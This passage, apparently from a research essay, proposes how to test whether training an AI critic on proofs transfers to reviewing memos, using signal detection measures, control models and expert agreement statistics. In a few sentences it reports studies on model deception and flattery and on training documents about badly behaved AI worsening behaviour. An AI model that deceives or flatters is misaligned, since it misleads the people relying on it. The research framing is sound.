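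Earlier training can change what a model learns from the same examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how the models should behave, then fine-tuned them. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on the documents. A developer could try this with critic models by training them on documents about what counts as good evidence in a memo before any training on proofs.

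Other results are less encouraging. Lindsey (2026) judges in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as their developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, training a model on documents about badly behaved AI made it behave worse in similar settings, but the effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. Documents about well-behaved AI made little difference to results on more realistic tests.

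Good generalisation is still possible. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents searched for ways to reduce ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark not used in the search, in longer conversations and on larger models. These methods were selected through a long search, so we can't infer from them what an ordinary training run would achieve. All of this evidence is about how models behave, and it applies to finding errors only by analogy.

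### Catching more errors or only objecting more

A critic's readiness to object is itself a disposition, and it's easy to mistake for skill. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates the two. It uses the hit rate H, the share of faulty passages the critic objects to, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of sound passages it objects to:

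- Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- Threshold: c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A critic with a higher d′ is better at telling faulty passages from sound ones, and one with a lower c objects more readily.

Suppose training on proofs changes a critic's results on memos like this:

| | Before training | After training |
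|---|---|---|
| Hits | 60% | 75% |
| False alarms | 20% | 40% |
| z(H) | 0.253 | 0.674 |
| z(F) | −0.842 | −0.253 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.10 | 0.93 |
| Threshold c | 0.29 | −0.21 |

A developer who counted only hits would report a gain of 15 percentage points. But the trained critic objects more often and is worse at telling faulty passages from sound ones. With its original sensitivity, the untrained critic would have caught 80% of the faults if it had objected often enough to raise false alarms on 40% of the sound passages.

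If 20 of a memo's 200 passages are faulty, the untrained critic makes 48 objections, of which 12 are right, and the trained critic makes 87, of which 15 are right. With the trained critic, the official would have to read 39 more objections to find three more faults.

That might be worthwhile if a missed fault is very costly. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which discusses how to test people who check AI's work, gives a formula for the best threshold. If correct decisions have no value beyond avoiding the cost of a mistake, it reduces to:

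evidence needed = (share of sound passages ÷ share of faulty ones) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

If there are nine sound passages for every faulty one, and a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, the critic should object only when the evidence is at least 9 × ⅓ = 3 times as likely in a faulty passage as in a sound one. If half the passages were faulty, as they might be in a training set, the threshold would be ⅓. A threshold that suits the training set can therefore be far too low for real memos.

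A model's threshold for reporting an error can move without any training. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five models reviewed restaurant recommendations, half of which contained a planted error. The evidence exposing the error was always visible to them. When the recommendation came with a detailed account of how an assistant had supposedly checked it, false alarms rose from 39% to 60%. The models caught almost every error either way, and d′ changed little, from 2.4 to 2.7. Counting misses and false alarms equally, the detailed account increased mistakes by about half. It would be worth including only if a miss were about fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm.

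People who learn to spot falsehoods can become more suspicious without becoming more accurate. In Bad News, an online game with more than a million players, people learn six techniques of misinformation by using them on imaginary followers. Players then rate false headlines as less reliable. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) describes a reanalysis that also took account of true headlines. In all but two cases, players had become more suspicious of headlines in general and no better at telling true from false.

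One of the exceptions, a study of 1,002 people in India, used one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, so the later set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the experiment with 150 Indian participants and swapped the sets for about half of them. They found no improvement in discrimination and no increase in suspicion. A few other recent studies found improvements, mostly very small.

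Peer reviewers, who criticise research papers for journals, are a closer match for the critic. In a randomised trial that Sara Schroter and colleagues published in 2004, trained reviewers at first found more major errors than untrained ones. ASAPbio reports that this benefit was no longer apparent six months later, and that trained reviewers were more likely to recommend rejection. The papers all contained planted errors, so we can't tell from the trial whether the training would also have made reviewers reject sound papers more often. According to a Cochrane review of ten studies, such training may slightly improve error detection.

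The most direct evidence on models comes from Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*. Their questions asked whether using a tool was wise, such as a humidifier in a very dry room or a dangerously wet one. They trained four models in two different ways:

- Training that made the models readier to answer yes also made them readier to act on six other benchmarks, which covered decisions such as whether to call a piece of software. Sensitivity hardly changed.
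- Training on the correct answers raised accuracy on new questions of the same kind by 17 to 24 percentage points. On the other benchmarks, it had no consistent effect, and training on shuffled answers produced changes just as large.

Here the threshold transferred but the skill did not, a comparison missing from Betley and colleagues' work. The test is limited because the training used only about 1,200 questions and the task was deciding when to act, not criticising. Part of the shift was also just a preference for the word "yes". But if critics learn the same way, training on proofs could easily change how often a critic objects to memos without improving its choice of objections. An increase would improve a critic that had objected too rarely and worsen one that had already objected too often.

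### A fair test

To find out whether critique skill transfers, a developer could start with four copies of one model:

| Copy | Extra training | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Proof critic | Find the first wrong step in each proof | Learns the skill being tested |
| Untrained critic | None | Shows what the model can already do |
| Control critic | Find the first step that introduces a new symbol, in the same proofs | Gets equal practice with the format, but none in judging correctness |
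| Memo critic | Find faults in memos | Shows how much improvement is possible |

The test of CriticGPT on answers outside code did not include even the untrained critic for comparison. The control critic serves as an active control group. Some of its training proofs should introduce no new symbol, just as some of the proof critic's training proofs contain no error, so that both learn to answer "none" equally often. Dong and colleagues trained each version three times, a sensible precaution because a single run may turn out unusually well or badly.

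All four copies would then review material at different distances from the training:

| Material | Distance in subject | How to tell whether a fault is real |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs from another branch of mathematics | Small | Logic |
| Explanations of proofs for beginners | Small | Teachers' judgment |
| Answers to law exam questions | Large | An answer key |
| Summaries of medical studies | Large | Comparison with the original study |
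| Policy memos on crime | Large | Specialists' judgment |

The proof critic must first beat the untrained and control critics on new proofs, to show that it has learned the original skill. If it then improves on law exams but not on explanations for beginners, the obstacle is probably the lack of an answer key rather than the change of subject.

Each kind of material should include sound work as well as planted and natural errors. Planted errors have known locations, but critics may do better on them than on real ones, as CriticGPT did, so specialists who have not seen the training data should plant them. Dong and colleagues' questions suggest using pairs of items in which the same knowledge leads to opposite answers. For example, in one memo, recorded assaults rise by 12% in the year the police change how they record them. In the other, assaults rise by the same amount but the recording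 method stays constant. A critic that objects to every before-and-after comparison will be right about the first memo and wrong about the second.

Natural errors are more realistic, but nobody knows how many there are. Two specialists can estimate the number by reviewing a memo separately. If one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20. The true number is probably higher, because both will tend to find the obvious errors.

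The proportion of faulty work also matters. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* cites evidence that the game raised people's ratings of true items when half the items were true, but not when most were false. A model that judges each memo in a new conversation can't adjust to the proportion as people can, but it might if it saw several memos together. Developers should therefore keep the memos separate or test more than one proportion. They should also give every critic the same instructions and background notes, since Chen and colleagues found that an accompanying note can change the false-alarm rate by 20 points.

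A developer would need to run the test with both a request to find faults and a neutral request for comments to separate a critic's ability to find faults from its disposition to do so. Reliably detecting a rise in hits from 60% to 75% would take about 150 faulty passages for each critic, or fewer if every critic reviews the same ones.

A single pair of hit and false-alarm rates may still give a misleading d′, because the formula assumes that scores for sound and faulty passages are equally spread out. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) recommends collecting confidence ratings, which show how a critic would perform at many thresholds. Developers can use these ratings to calculate the AUC, a measure that doesn't depend on any one threshold and that Wang and colleagues used for their coding critics. If the proof critic has a higher AUC on memos than both the untrained critic and the control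 critic, it has become better at telling good work from bad. If its hits and false alarms have risen but its AUC has not, only its threshold has changed.

### Scoring critiques when experts disagree

A hit should count only if the critic objects for the right reason. Chen and colleagues checked this, and 98% of their reviewers' hits named the requirement that the recommendation broke. They could check because they had planted the faults themselves. For a natural fault in a memo, specialists have to decide whether an objection is right, and they may disagree.

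Developers can measure how far specialists agree with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two criminologists judge 100 objections, each accepts half of them, and they agree on 80. They would agree on about 50 by chance, so κ = (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. When two people sorted the reasons that Chen and colleagues' reviewers gave for false alarms, κ was 0.87. The researchers reported this figure and left the disagreements unresolved. Leaving them unresolved is reasonable when there are few, but judgments about policy memos will probably produce many more.

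A majority vote would hide the most interesting disagreements. If only one of five specialists knows that the police changed their recording method, the other four may reject the best objection to the memo. The specialists could vote, read each other's reasons and evidence, and then vote again. If an objection gains support in the second vote, the specialists who first rejected it probably lacked a relevant fact. If they accept the same facts but remain divided, they are probably applying different standards, and there may be no correct answer for the critic to find.

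Specialists should list the memo's faults before they see any critique, because a persuasive objection could convince them that a sound passage is faulty. They should not know who wrote each objection. Including some objections written by people would show whether the models come close to a human reviewer.

The developer can then calculate each critic's d′ separately using each specialist's judgments. The scores will differ between specialists, perhaps by a lot, but the developer only needs to compare the critics. If the proof critic scores higher than the control critic on every specialist's judgments, the specialists' disagreements don't affect the conclusion. If it scores higher on the economist's judgments but lower on the criminologist's, whether training on proofs made it a better or worse critic depends on which specialist is judging.
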